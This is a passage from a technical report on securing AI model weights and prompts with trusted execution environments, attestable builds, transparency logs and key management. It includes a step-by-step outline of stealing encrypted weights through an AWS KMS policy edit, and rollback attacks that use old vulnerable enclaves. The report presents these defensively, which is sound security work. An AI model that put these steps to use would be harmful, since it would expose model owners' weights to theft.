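If the suspect compiler has no backdoor and compilation is deterministic, the binaries match. A backdoor makes them differ, unless the second compiler contains the same one. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that one must still find a trustworthy second compiler and a safe machine to run it on. The Bootstrappable Builds project instead builds modern tools from as little precompiled code as possible. Both methods lower *q*, which adding more builders cannot do.

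### Signed provenance

Most users will never rebuild anything, so they need evidence they can check quickly. Build provenance records which source, tools and machine produced a binary. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, defines a common format for such records and grades the process that creates them. Hugenroth and colleagues summarise its levels as follows:

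| Level | Requirement | Main problem addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the developer built the package | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

A signature proves who issued the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true or that the pipeline used the right source. In the March attack on LiteLLM, the attackers bypassed the pipeline, so a user who insisted on provenance from the usual pipeline would have rejected their files. In the October attack, the official pipeline signed the malware. Only a stricter check, such as one that also required the official repository as the source, might have caught it. Even that would have failed if the attacker had used their control of the official repository to change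 the code there.

In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) make the related criticism that ordinary provenance shows only that some system made a statement. A compromised build server can alter a binary and then sign a well-formed record that names the clean source.

### Building inside an enclave

Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the build itself inside a TEE, so that the hardware vouches for the record. In their system, which they call attestable builds, the process goes like this:

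1. The host starts a new enclave from a public image. A small program inside, the enclave client, will observe the build.
2. The client opens a sandbox, a restricted area within the enclave, and the sandbox downloads the source code.
3. The sandbox reports the hash of the source to the client, which stores it and accepts no later changes.
4. The build runs in the sandbox and produces a binary, whose hash the sandbox also reports.
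5. The hardware signs attestation evidence covering the enclave's measurement, the source hash and the binary's hash.
6. The service publishes the evidence in a transparency log, and the enclave shuts down.

The sandbox is necessary because a build can run any code in the project. The TEE protects the client from the host, but attestation covers only what was present at start-up. Without the sandbox, a malicious build script could therefore alter the stored source hash.

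Hugenroth and colleagues tested the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with 11 programs, including the Linux kernel, the large compiler Clang and five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. Building all of them took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the enclave, 14% longer. A hardened sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes, 62% longer than on the ordinary server. Starting the enclave added about 42 seconds to each build, which a company could avoid by keeping some enclaves running in advance. These delays are small for a program that changes every few weeks. Adapting a project typically meant editing fewer than ten lines of its build instructions, while making a build reproducible can take weeks of work.

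A user who relies on a build record from a TEE has to trust the TEE's maker. This is a problem if the maker is also the party under suspicion. Amazon makes Nitro, so a build record from a Nitro enclave gives a model owner little protection against Amazon as the service provider. Arko and Asad's system, Kettle, instead relies on AMD's or Intel's keys. Hugenroth and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement that runs the same reproducible build in TEEs from several makers. If the outputs match, the user is safe from a backdoored TEE as long as one of the makers is honest, although a compromised compiler would still affect every build.

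The enclave that performs the build also needs a trustworthy image, which raises the original problem again. Kettle makes that image reproducible, so that a sceptic can rebuild it once and then accept evidence from every product built with it. Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox, which Arko and Asad list as a longer-term goal. Until it does, its records are less reliable when the project's own build scripts are untrusted.

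Hugenroth and colleagues believe their method would have prevented or substantially hindered the attacks on SolarWinds and XZ Utils. Their case is strong for SolarWinds, where the attackers interfered with the build server. For XZ Utils, the method would have forced the attacker to put the malicious file in the repository, where a reviewer might have noticed it. Neither attestable nor reproducible builds detect a backdoor in the source.

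Attestable builds have a clear advantage over rebuilding for companies that want to keep their code private. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a build whose source and binary both stay private. The public evidence contains only their hashes, and an auditor who has read the source can vouch for the version that matches the source hash. The hospital could then rely on the audit without seeing the code. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores an alternative in which the builder provides a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler produced the binary from a particular source. This would remove the need to trust the hardware maker, but such proofs require far more computation than an ordinary build.

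### What is possible with CUDA and PyTorch

An inference server is harder to reproduce than a small loader. It usually contains PyTorch, an open-source library for running and training models, and CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Engineers can compile PyTorch from source, but Nvidia distributes important CUDA libraries only as binaries, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them.

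A model owner can still make the assembly of the image reproducible. If every builder starts from the same Nvidia and PyTorch files, identified by hash, and uses the same fixed timestamps, they can all get the same measurement. Matching measurements show that nobody altered those files or added others during assembly. They would not reveal a backdoor introduced when Nvidia or the PyTorch project built the files, because it would appear in every copy, like the compromised shared tool in the formula.

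Builds of confidential virtual machines can sometimes be reproduced, although one developer whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed considered this "clearly infeasible" across such large software stacks. The researchers reproduced the measurement of a complete AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine from a newer version of Secret Network, and Cohere promises reproducible builds for its encrypted inference service. But the Intel TDX version of the same virtual machine matched on only two of five measurements, and a reproducible image remains future work for OpenPcc.

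Attestable builds are probably the more practical option for PyTorch and the owner's own code, because the prototype built Clang and the Linux kernel without changes to their source. Nvidia could issue similar evidence for its closed libraries without publishing them. Until it does, a model owner has to trust Nvidia for those libraries, as it already does for the GPU's firmware.

With Anthropic's proposed small loader, less software would need this treatment, but the loader would still rely on a signature from Anthropic's own build server. That suits a company protecting its weights from a cloud provider, but a hospital that wanted assurance about its prompts would again have to trust a build that one party controls.

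## Deciding which enclave versions may receive keys

A reproducible or attested build ties an enclave's measurement to its source code, but the measurement has no effect until someone adds it to a verifier's list of reference values. The running example needs two lists. The KMS uses one to decide which enclaves may receive the data key, and the hospital's software uses the other to decide where to send patient records.

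An attacker who can add an entry to the KMS's list doesn't need to break the TEE. They can add the measurement of a program that leaks the weights, and the KMS will release the key to that program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the KMS policy can in effect decrypt the model. A false entry in the hospital's list exposes prompts in the same way. Deleting entries is less harmful because it only stops the service.

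### Who writes the list

| Where the list is kept | Who can change it | Who could notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| KMS policy | The KMS's administrators | Whoever reviews the policy's change history |
| Inside the client program | The program's developer, through a new release | Anyone who compares releases, if the code is open |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator, by adding an entry | Anyone who monitors the log |
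| Signed file that accompanies the model | The parties whose signatures the file requires | Those parties |

The developers of solstone, a journal program that can send work to a model in Microsoft's cloud, compile the reference values into its open-source code. They therefore cannot change what the program accepts without visibly issuing a new release to everyone, as jer and extro explain in *confidential processing* (2026). But an installed copy probably keeps accepting a withdrawn value until the user updates the program.

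A developer can calculate the measurement of their own program but often not that of the firmware beneath it. Those values have to come from the makers of the chip and server. The security blog Unmitigated Risk blames their absence for the limited success of trusted platform modules. These chips combine the measurements of successive boot stages in a register:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ measurement)

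The symbol ‖ means the chip joins the two numbers before hashing them. A change to any stage changes the final value. If a register covers firmware with four current versions, a bootloader with three and a kernel with five, a verifier that checks only the final value needs 60 reference values. According to Unmitigated Risk, nobody built the infrastructure to distribute and maintain such values at scale. A common format called CoRIM had reached its ninth draft by December 2025, but few vendors were publishing measurements. In an IDC survey that month, 84% of respondents called checking attestation evidence their top challenge with confidential computing.

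### How a transparency log works

A company that controls the list could approve a special build for one customer, use it to read that customer's prompts, and remove the entry afterwards. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. The process has four steps:

1. The developer adds the measurement of each release to the log before any machine runs it, and publishes the program for others to inspect.
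2. The log's operator signs a short summary of all the entries, called the root, and supplies a proof that the measurement is among them.
3. The verifier refuses any enclave whose measurement has no valid proof, even if the developer signed the program.
4. Outsiders monitor the log for unexpected entries and compare the roots that different people have received.

The proof can be short because most logs arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the root is

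H(H(A ‖ B) ‖ H(C ‖ D))

where H is the hash function. To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends D and H(A ‖ B). The verifier calculates H(C ‖ D), combines it with H(A ‖ B), and checks that the result equals the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar proof shows that a newer root still includes every older entry.

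A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log, showing the hospital one that includes a malicious build and auditors one that doesn't. Every proof would be valid within its own version. The hospital and an auditor can detect the deception by comparing roots for the same number of entries, which would differ. Some logs automate this comparison with witnesses, independent organisations that sign a root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. In October 2024, a commenter on the Hacker News thread *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* asked Apple to add witness signatures to its log.

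Logs protect prompts better than weights. If the model owner's KMS accepts only logged measurements, a corrupt administrator has to publish the measurement of the program used to steal the weights. An observer may then identify the culprit, but only after the theft. A provider that wants to read prompts for months has to go unnoticed that whole time. To give observers a chance to notice a malicious program before it receives the weights, the owner can make the KMS wait, say, three days after a measurement appears before accepting it. Like a cooldown on new software packages, this delay needs an exception for urgent fixes, and the exception needs approval from more than one person.

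### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac, and is designed to keep the user's data from everyone else, including Apple. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company records the measurements of all code that runs on PCC servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts the key for its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log. If Apple ran an unlogged build, devices would refuse to send it anything.

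Apple also publishes the software image of every production release so researchers can check it against the log, either within 90 days of the log entry or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A device may therefore send data to a release that outsiders cannot yet inspect. The log guarantees that they can inspect it later, and Apple cannot remove the entry undetected in the meantime. Apple also gives researchers a virtual environment for running PCC software on a Mac, publishes some of the source code and pays rewards for important findings.

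A 2026 finding shows both the value of this openness and its limits. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a flaw in the program that sets up a node at startup. The flaw let an attacker write files with full privileges. In Apple's virtual environment, the researcher used such a file to redirect operating data to an outside server. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists app identifiers, token counts and response times among the exposed data. The attestation evidence apparently did not cover the storage area that held the file, so a modified node could look identical to a clean one. WhatsApp's unmeasured environment variables were a similar weakness. A log could not have revealed either weakness, because it contains only what the measurement covers. The tests did not involve any production nodes, and Apple paid the researcher $150,000.

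Apple's control of the hardware is a further limit. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could use those keys to sign false evidence that names a logged release. It has since addressed part of this problem for PCC nodes outside its own data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes the service's extension to Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. On these machines, software attestation for components that could leak user data if compromised depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An append-only ledger also lists all the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and it planned to phase in the full set of protections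 over the summer.

Google's Private AI Compute also has a transparency log, called T-Log. NCC Group (2025) assessed the log's cryptography, along with other components, in a 44-person-day stage of its review.

### Old enclaves with known flaws

A log entry is permanent, so it doesn't by itself show that a release is still safe to use. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the PCC flaw, lists 5E290.3 as the fixed release but gives no date on which devices stopped accepting earlier ones. Until a verifier rejects a vulnerable release, publishing the fix helps attackers, because comparing the two versions can reveal the flaw.

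An old enclave can still produce valid evidence after someone finds a bug in it, because its measurement hasn't changed and the hardware will sign that measurement whenever the enclave runs. The host can therefore keep an old image, start it after everyone else has upgraded, and request the data key from the KMS. If the KMS releases the key, the host exploits the bug and copies the weights. Deleting the image from the provider's servers doesn't stop an attacker who has kept a copy.

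Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, after research that Akamai published in 2025. Akamai was studying a Windows feature that isolates part of a program's memory even from the operating system's kernel. It looked for a properly signed but flawed enclave module that malware could exploit, and found one from Microsoft's Edge browser. Thinkst's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* summarises the resulting demonstration, Mirage, which uses this approach to help malware evade detection in memory. Akamai's aim was not to steal a model key, but both attacks are possible because a signature on old software remains valid after its flaws become known.

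The Edge module also shows that one update may not be enough. According to Outflank's *Secure Enclaves for Offensive Operations (Part II)*, the original flaw let a caller read and write the enclave's memory. Microsoft added a check on the addresses the caller supplied, but the caller could still change the data after the check and before the enclave used it. A verifier that rejected only the original version would still have accepted a vulnerable one.

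### A patch day

Suppose 200 servers run version 7 of the enclave program, and a researcher reports that a malformed prompt can take it over. An orderly replacement might go as follows:

1. The model owner's engineers fix the bug and build version 8, and the other parties check the build.
2. The engineers publish the new measurement in the log and add it to the KMS's list and the hospital's.
3. The provider replaces the enclaves in batches. At ten servers every 15 minutes, this takes five hours.
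4. The model owner and the hospital delete version 7 from their lists.
5. The provider shuts down any remaining version 7 enclaves, and the model owner uses the KMS's records to account for every enclave that received the key.

The last two steps are separate because deleting a reference value affects only future requests. An enclave that already has the key keeps it, along with the decrypted weights, until it stops. The host controls when that happens, so a hostile provider could keep one version 7 enclave running and attack it for as long as it wanted. The hospital also has to update its list, or the host could send patient records to that enclave.

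The model owner can limit this risk by making permission expire. For example, each enclave could have to present fresh evidence every hour and wipe the key if the KMS refuses to renew permission. This works if the enclave is intact and has a trustworthy clock, but an attacker who has taken over the enclave can ignore the instruction to wipe the key. Replacing the data key after a theft protects only models the attacker has not yet obtained, because the old key still opens any copy of the encrypted file that the attacker has saved.

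Expiring permission also makes an emergency more disruptive. Without expiry, the owner could delete version 7 from the KMS's list before version 8 was ready, and the running enclaves would keep running. If 2% of the servers restarted each day and the fix took three days, about 12 of the 200 would be out of service by then. With hourly renewal, all 200 would stop within an hour. As a compromise, the owner could let existing enclaves renew but refuse the key to new ones. This stops the host from starting new copies of version 7, but leaves the running copies vulnerable to malformed prompts. For the bug in this example, the owner would also have to filter the prompts or accept an outage.

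### Minimum versions

Deleting old measurements one at a time is error-prone, so many TEEs support a security version number. The developer raises it only when a release fixes a vulnerability, and the hardware includes it in the signed evidence. If version 8 raises the number from 3 to 4, a rule that requires at least 4 rejects every earlier build signed by the same developer. The rule is particularly useful for a verifier that accepts any program with the right signature, because it has no list of versions to delete from.

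Similar rules apply to firmware. Solstone's client reads the processor's firmware level from the chip's own certificate and sends nothing if the level is below a minimum, as jer and extro describe. OpenPcc accepts outdated processors, which is riskier but keeps machines in service until they are updated.

*SGX.fail* tracked updates from six motherboard makers for six prominent vulnerabilities in Intel SGX. About 52 days after a vulnerability became public, the makers had released updates for half their product lines. Owners then had to install the updates, often by hand. Raising the minimum accepted version on the day of disclosure would have locked out most of these machines for weeks, but waiting would have meant sending secrets to machines with published flaws. Unmitigated Risk notes that, in 2022, vulnerable platforms still counted as trusted months after disclosure. Large cloud providers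 can probably update faster than the owners of individual machines, but the security of a model on a customer's premises depends on how promptly that customer installs updates.

Weights and prompts can have different deadlines. The host can choose which machine requests the data key, so the weights are only as secure as the oldest firmware the KMS accepts. A model owner could require the newest firmware for its most valuable model and run smaller models on the remaining machines until they are updated. The hospital could set its own minimum based on how sensitive its records are.

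### The Weight Custody Manifest

A KMS policy applies only to the KMS that holds it, which is awkward when a model goes to many customers with different infrastructure. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open draft standard that attaches the release conditions to the model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights, lists the accepted measurements of the program that will run them, and specifies what hardware evidence that program must present. Both the model's builder and the custodian, which operates the key-release service, sign the manifest.

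Because both signatures are required, an attacker who steals one signing key cannot approve a malicious program. However, the attacker could write a new manifest and sign it with two keys of their own. The key-release service therefore stores the identity of the manifest that the parties approved and rejects any other, even if its signatures are valid. This should also block an old manifest that still lists a vulnerable enclave, provided the custodian updates the stored identity when the list changes.

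The public demonstration tests this decision with two requests. The key-release service releases a key for the request with the approved measurement and refuses the one with a different measurement. Both requests use synthetic evidence, which software generates without a TEE, and the key is a placeholder. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the service and the program requesting the key run in one ordinary Python process. The demonstration shows that the code compares measurements correctly, but it loads no weights and so provides no evidence that they would stay secret.

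The software passes all 91 tests in the accompanying suite, but the suite is similarly limited because it uses made-up certificate authorities and does not check the cryptography of GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Those runs are more relevant evidence, but the report of them comes from the standard's developer, and a model owner would still need to test the machines it plans to use.

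The standard also requires enclaves still running after a patch day to renew their authorisation at set intervals. If it lapses, they must stop serving the model and wipe the key. The Agentic AI Foundation leaves deployment teams to build this into their inference software and supply a suitable clock. It warns that a status change in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

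## Encrypting the model and choosing who holds its keys

A strict list of approved enclaves protects the weights only if no other copy is easier to steal. When training ends, the weights are ordinary files on the model owner's storage, and anyone who can read those files does not need to attack the enclave. Copies may also remain in backups, in checkpoints saved during training and on machines that engineers used for testing.

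### Destroying the plaintext copy or never making one

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with these copies. The owner can harden the training servers, encrypt the finished model and immediately destroy the plaintext. Alternatively, it can train and encrypt the model inside a TEE, so that no plaintext ever exists outside it.

Deleting the plaintext model after encrypting it lets the owner train at full speed on ordinary hardware. However, the owner can delete only the copies it knows about, and an intruder may have taken one before training finished. If the owner loses the data key after deleting the plaintext, it has to repeat the whole training run. It therefore needs a backup of the key, which gives thieves another target.

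Confidential training suits models so dangerous that even the owner's staff should have no access to the weights, but it is difficult at scale. Asad and Grunseid measured their 10% to 13% slowdown on a single server. A run across thousands of GPUs would probably slow down much more, because its servers have to exchange data.

Training data is usually too large for protected memory, so it stays on the host's disk, where the host can alter a record just before the enclave reads it. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) detects this by hashing each record together with its index as the enclave reads it, then multiplying the hashes modulo a large prime. Training usually samples records at random, so the product has to be the same in any order. For example, toy hashes of 3, 5 and 7 with a modulus of 11 always give 6. If the enclave asks for record 4 and the host supplies record 9, the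 enclave hashes record 9's contents with index 4, and the product changes.

On an Intel TDX machine with one H100, this check lengthened a GPT-2 training run from 401 to 425 minutes. GPT-2 has 124 million weights and the model in the running example has about 8,000 times as many, so the test is weak evidence about training a leading model this way.

Fine-tuning inside a TEE is more practical. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about four to eight billion weights, and their measurements added at most 2.3% overhead to working in the TEE. But if the base model was trained outside, the owner still has to destroy its plaintext. A thief who found a copy would only have to repeat the last stage of training, which takes the least compute. For now, most owners of the largest models will have to rely on destroying the plaintext.

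### Data keys and wrapping keys

The wrapping key in the KMS encrypts only the data key, so the KMS never has to process the model. When an enclave starts, it sends the KMS only the wrapped data key, which can be stored beside the 2 TB model file.

A good KMS never reveals the wrapping key to anyone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker therefore needs only permission under the KMS policy, not the key itself.

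Two keys also make rotation, the regular replacement of keys, easier. The KMS can replace the wrapping key by decrypting the 32-byte data key and encrypting it again under the new wrapping key. Replacing the data key takes more work, because the owner has to re-encrypt all 2 TB and send the new file to every site. The encryption alone takes about 17 minutes at 2 GB per second.

Neither kind of rotation protects a file that an attacker has already copied, but both limit how much one stolen key exposes. For the same reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one KMS key. Giving each version of the model its own data key is a sensible minimum.

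### Why 2 TB needs at least 30 pieces

AES-GCM is the usual way to encrypt the weights. AES is the cipher, and GCM is a method for applying it to long data. GCM takes the key and a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key, and encrypts a series of counter values. This produces a stream of unpredictable bits called the keystream, which GCM combines with the data using exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. GCM also calculates a tag, a checksum that only someone with the key can produce, which lets the recipient detect changes.

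The counter is 32 bits long, and the standard reserves two of its values. Each remaining value encrypts a block of 16 bytes, so the most that one call can encrypt is

(2<sup>32</sup> − 2) × 16 = 68,719,476,704 bytes,

or about 64 GiB. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, sets this limit for the US standards agency NIST. Dividing 2 TB by it gives 29.1, so the owner has to split the model into at least 30 pieces. Beyond the limit the counter would repeat, and so would the keystream. NIST's *Block Cipher Modes of Operation in the SP 800-38 Series* (2023) calls the result "a complete breakdown in security".

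Smaller pieces are better in practice. The enclave should not use any decrypted data until it has checked the tag, which covers the whole piece. With 64 GiB pieces, it would have to hold an entire piece in memory before it could use the first weight. NIST warns that software often avoids such waits by releasing data before the check, which allows attacks. With 1 GB pieces, the enclave would run 2,000 separate checks with little waiting.

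#### Repeated nonces

Each piece needs its own nonce. Suppose the owner encrypts two pieces with the same key and nonce, so both have the same keystream. In a four-bit example:

| | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 1100 | 0101 |
| Keystream | 0110 | 0110 |
| Ciphertext | 1010 | 0011 |

The XOR of the two ciphertexts is 1001, which is also the XOR of the two plaintexts, because the keystream cancels out. An attacker who knows the first plaintext can calculate the second without the key. Many AI models are fine-tuned versions of freely downloadable ones, so this could easily happen with them. If the owner encrypted a public model and its own secret version with the same key and nonces, the attacker could use the public weights to recover the secret ones.

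A repeated nonce is also likely to reveal the secret value that GCM uses to calculate tags. The attacker can then change the encrypted weights and attach a valid tag. Dworkin says that never repeating a nonce is almost as important as keeping the key secret.

Nonces usually repeat because of a simple mistake, such as a script that restarts its count from zero after a crash or two machines that both start at zero. In one approved scheme, 32 bits of the nonce identify the machine and the other 64 count its calls, and the count has to survive a power failure. An owner who creates a new data key for every version and encrypts that version on one machine only needs to number the pieces and use those numbers as nonces.

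The owner can also choose nonces at random, but then no more than 2<sup>32</sup> calls may use the same key. How soon the owner reaches this limit depends on the size of the pieces.

| Piece size | Pieces in the 2 TB model | Times one key can encrypt the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 64 GiB | 30 | About 143 million |
| 1 GB | 2,000 | About 2.1 million |
| 4 KiB, as on many disks | About 488 million | 8 |

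Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the size of the weights makes it easier to exceed a cipher's limits. This is unlikely when the weights are encrypted in large pieces, but an owner who used 4 KiB pieces and random nonces to encrypt the model separately for each of 200 servers under one key would pass the limit at the ninth server.

The IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, suggests using AES-GCM-SIV when the owner cannot guarantee unique nonces, for instance because several machines encrypt with one key. This variant tolerates repeated nonces much better than AES-GCM and can run at about two-thirds of the speed.

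#### Pieces in the wrong order

A valid tag shows that nobody has changed a piece, but not where the piece belongs in the model. If each nonce is stored beside its piece, the host can swap pieces 700 and 701 along with their nonces and tags. Both will decrypt correctly, and the enclave will load a scrambled model. If two versions of the model share a data key, the host could also mix pieces from both, perhaps removing a safety correction from some layers.

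GCM can prevent this because its tag can also cover unencrypted data. The owner should include the model's version, the piece's number and the total number of pieces in that data. The enclave then supplies the values it expects, and the check fails if a piece is in the wrong place or comes from another version. The total lets the enclave detect whether the host has left off the end of the file.

#### The coming revision

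NIST is revising the 2007 standard and decided in 2024 to remove tags shorter than 96 bits, which are riskier for long pieces. According to Dworkin, a carefully forged piece has a chance of roughly *n*/2<sup>*t*</sup> of passing the check, where *n* is the number of blocks and *t* is the tag length in bits. For a piece of the maximum size, this is about one in four billion with a 64-bit tag and one in 2<sup>96</sup> with a 128-bit tag.

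NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) identified the limit on random nonces as a problem for heavy users. The *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes an additional mode, wGCM, with 256-bit blocks and a 64-bit counter, which would be long enough to encrypt the whole model in one call. As of June 2026, NIST had not written a draft, so model owners should continue to work within the 2007 limits.

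### Three places for the KMS

Anyone who can make the KMS unwrap the data key can read the weights, however carefully the owner encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the KMS.

| Location | Who could bypass the release policy | What the owner has to build | Suitable for SL4 or SL5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's KMS, in the owner's account | Administrators of the account, the provider, or an intruder at either | Very little | No |
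| A machine the owner controls | The owner's own administrators, an intruder, or a company that hosts the machine | Key storage, evidence checking and a secure connection to the enclaves | No |
| Inside an enclave | Someone who breaks the TEE or finds a flaw in the KMS program | KMS software that can keep its keys without ordinary storage | Yes, alongside the other measures |

The provider's key management service (KMS) is the most convenient place to keep the wrapping key, and some providers' services can already check attestation evidence from their own enclaves. But if the model owner distrusts the provider, this choice undermines the main purpose of the design. The provider stores both the encrypted model file and the wrapping key, and only its own rules stop it from using the key to decrypt the model.

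An owner that runs its own KMS no longer depends on those rules. Nvidia's reference architecture works this way and makes the model provider responsible for key release, the verifier and the reference values. The owner has to get all three right, since a mistake in checking attestation evidence could release the key to any program. The owner's enclaves also cannot start if the connection to the KMS fails.

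Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but that is true only if the attacker controls nothing beyond the cloud account. An administrator of the owner's machine could still change its policy or replace its software.

RAND's condition for SL4 is that the key originate in the TEE and never be stored elsewhere, so only the enclave can hold it. If the rules for releasing the key are part of the measured program, no administrator can read the key or change those rules to release it. But some enclaves lack permanent storage or a reliable private source of random numbers, so the KMS may have to keep its keys in the memory of an enclave that never stops. If the owner has also destroyed the plaintext weights, a power failure could make the model unrecoverable. The owner would probably need several KMS enclaves in different buildings,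 each able to pass the keys to an attested replacement.

The reference design also does not specify how many servers would share such a key. If each of the 200 servers generated its own, the owner would have to prepare 200 encrypted copies, or 400 TB in total. If the enclaves passed one key among themselves, a flaw in any of them could expose it. The weights also have to be encrypted inside a TEE. This is simple after confidential training, but otherwise it requires importing the plaintext into the TEE and then destroying the original.

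### Stealing the weights with one policy edit

The weakness of the cloud provider's KMS is easiest to see in an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline for AWS. The KMS policy releases the data key only to the approved enclave, and neither the TEE nor the cipher has a flaw. The attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker obtains an administrator's access to the model owner's AWS account, for example by deceiving an employee, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider.
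2. They search the account and find the encrypted model in a storage bucket, along with the name of the KMS key that protects it.
3. They copy the 2 TB file and the wrapped data key.
4. They add a line to the key's policy that allows their own account identity to decrypt, with no requirement for attestation evidence.
5. They send the wrapped data key to the KMS, which checks the new policy and returns the data key.
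6. They decrypt the weights on their own computer and change the policy back.

The attacker never starts an enclave. The KMS follows its policy correctly throughout, so better attestation would not help.

AWS's usual settings separate the people who manage a key from those who can decrypt with it, but the separation is weak. AWS's *Default key policy* warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions the policy does not list, because they can edit the policy. They can also create grants, which are separate permissions to use a key, and people who manage a key's tags may be able to control access too. The default policy also lets the account's general access rules permit use of the key, so some administrators can gain access without editing the key policy. An alarm triggered only by edits to that policy would miss these other routes.

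The owner can write a narrower policy. AWS's *Key policies in Amazon KMS* says that nobody, including the root user, the account's most powerful identity, has access to a key unless a policy or grant allows it. AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* recommends strongly controlling who can change or attach policies. The owner could require two people to approve each policy change, and keep the key and the encrypted model in separate accounts with different administrators.

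The owner might go further and let nobody edit the policy. By default, though, AWS rejects a new key if its creator could not change the policy later, because a mistake could otherwise make the key unmanageable. If an owner does lock itself out, AWS tells it to contact customer support to regain access. A strict policy can therefore stop the owner's administrators, but the provider can still bypass it.

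### Logging decryptions and disconnecting the KMS

A log of every decryption can reveal such a theft. If 2% of the 200 servers restart each day, the KMS should receive about four requests a day, each with attestation evidence from an approved enclave. A request that matches no restart warrants investigation, and one without attestation evidence is almost certainly an attack or a serious mistake.

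The log will not stop the theft, because a single successful request yields the data key. An alarm on any permission change gives the owner a better chance, since the attacker has to make that change first. The alarm would have to block decryption automatically, because a prepared attacker needs only seconds between the change and the request. The log also has to be stored where the KMS's administrators cannot delete it.

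For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. If the owner connected it for two 15-minute periods a day, an attacker with stolen credentials could use the KMS only 2% of the time. A server that crashed between those periods might have to wait almost 12 hours to restart, so the owner would need spare servers.

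This measure is much stronger for a machine the owner can physically unplug. In AWS KMS, the equivalent is to disable the key, but AWS normally gives key administrators permission to enable it again. The attacker in the policy-edit example could therefore re-enable the key with the same stolen access.

Enclaves also can't renew their permission every hour if the KMS that grants it is offline. The owner could have a separate service grant the renewals instead. That service would not hold the wrapping key, so it could stay online without exposing the weights.

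### Proving which model the enclave has loaded

The hospital also needs to know that it is getting the right model. The reference design's enclave is a generic loader, so its measurement is the same whether it runs the trillion-weight model, a cheaper substitute or a version altered to give dangerous advice.

Encryption alone does not stop a KMS administrator from substituting a changed model, so the owner can also sign the model with a private key that the KMS's administrators do not have. The enclave image contains the matching public key and rejects any model without a valid signature. A public key is not secret, so including it does not break the rule against secrets in the image. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar design, developed with the open-source project Tinfoil, in which the owner encrypts and signs the weights and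 publishes them as a container image.

A signature shows only that the owner approved the model at some point, so a withdrawn version still passes the check. It also doesn't protect the hospital from the owner, who could sign a cheaper model and charge for the better one. To detect such a swap, the enclave can hash the weights it has loaded and include the hash in its attestation evidence. The hospital then compares this hash with that of the version it agreed to use or the version an independent auditor tested.

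The hash should cover the decrypted weights, because a hash of the encrypted file does not fully establish which model is running. NIST mentions an attack on GCM in which someone who chooses the keys creates one ciphertext that decrypts to different plaintexts under two keys. Researchers used it against Facebook's system for reporting abusive attachments. Making two working models this way might be difficult.

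#### PAL*M

The PAL*M system records more than the identity of the model. For a single answer, it works like this:

1. The hospital's request includes the prompt and a fresh challenge, which prevents anyone from reusing old evidence.
2. The enclave loads the model and its tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, and hashes both along with the prompt.
3. It runs the model on a GPU that has supplied its own attestation evidence, then hashes the answer.
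4. It puts the hashes, the challenge and the type of operation into the TDX evidence, which the hardware signs.
5. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects.

The hospital can then confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer to its prompt. Chantasantitam and colleagues also show how to link such records. Evidence from fine-tuning can establish that a model was fine-tuned on a given dataset, and evidence from inference that the same model produced the answer.

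Hashing the model takes most of the extra time. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB file, one answer took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5. Over a session of 50 prompts, the total rose by only 13%, from 227 to 256 seconds, because the enclave did not have to rehash the model for each prompt.

At the same rate, hashing the example model would take about an hour. The enclave could shorten this by hashing the 2,000 pieces in parallel, and on 32 processor cores it might finish in two minutes. It would need to hash the model only when loading it, provided the weights then stayed in protected memory.

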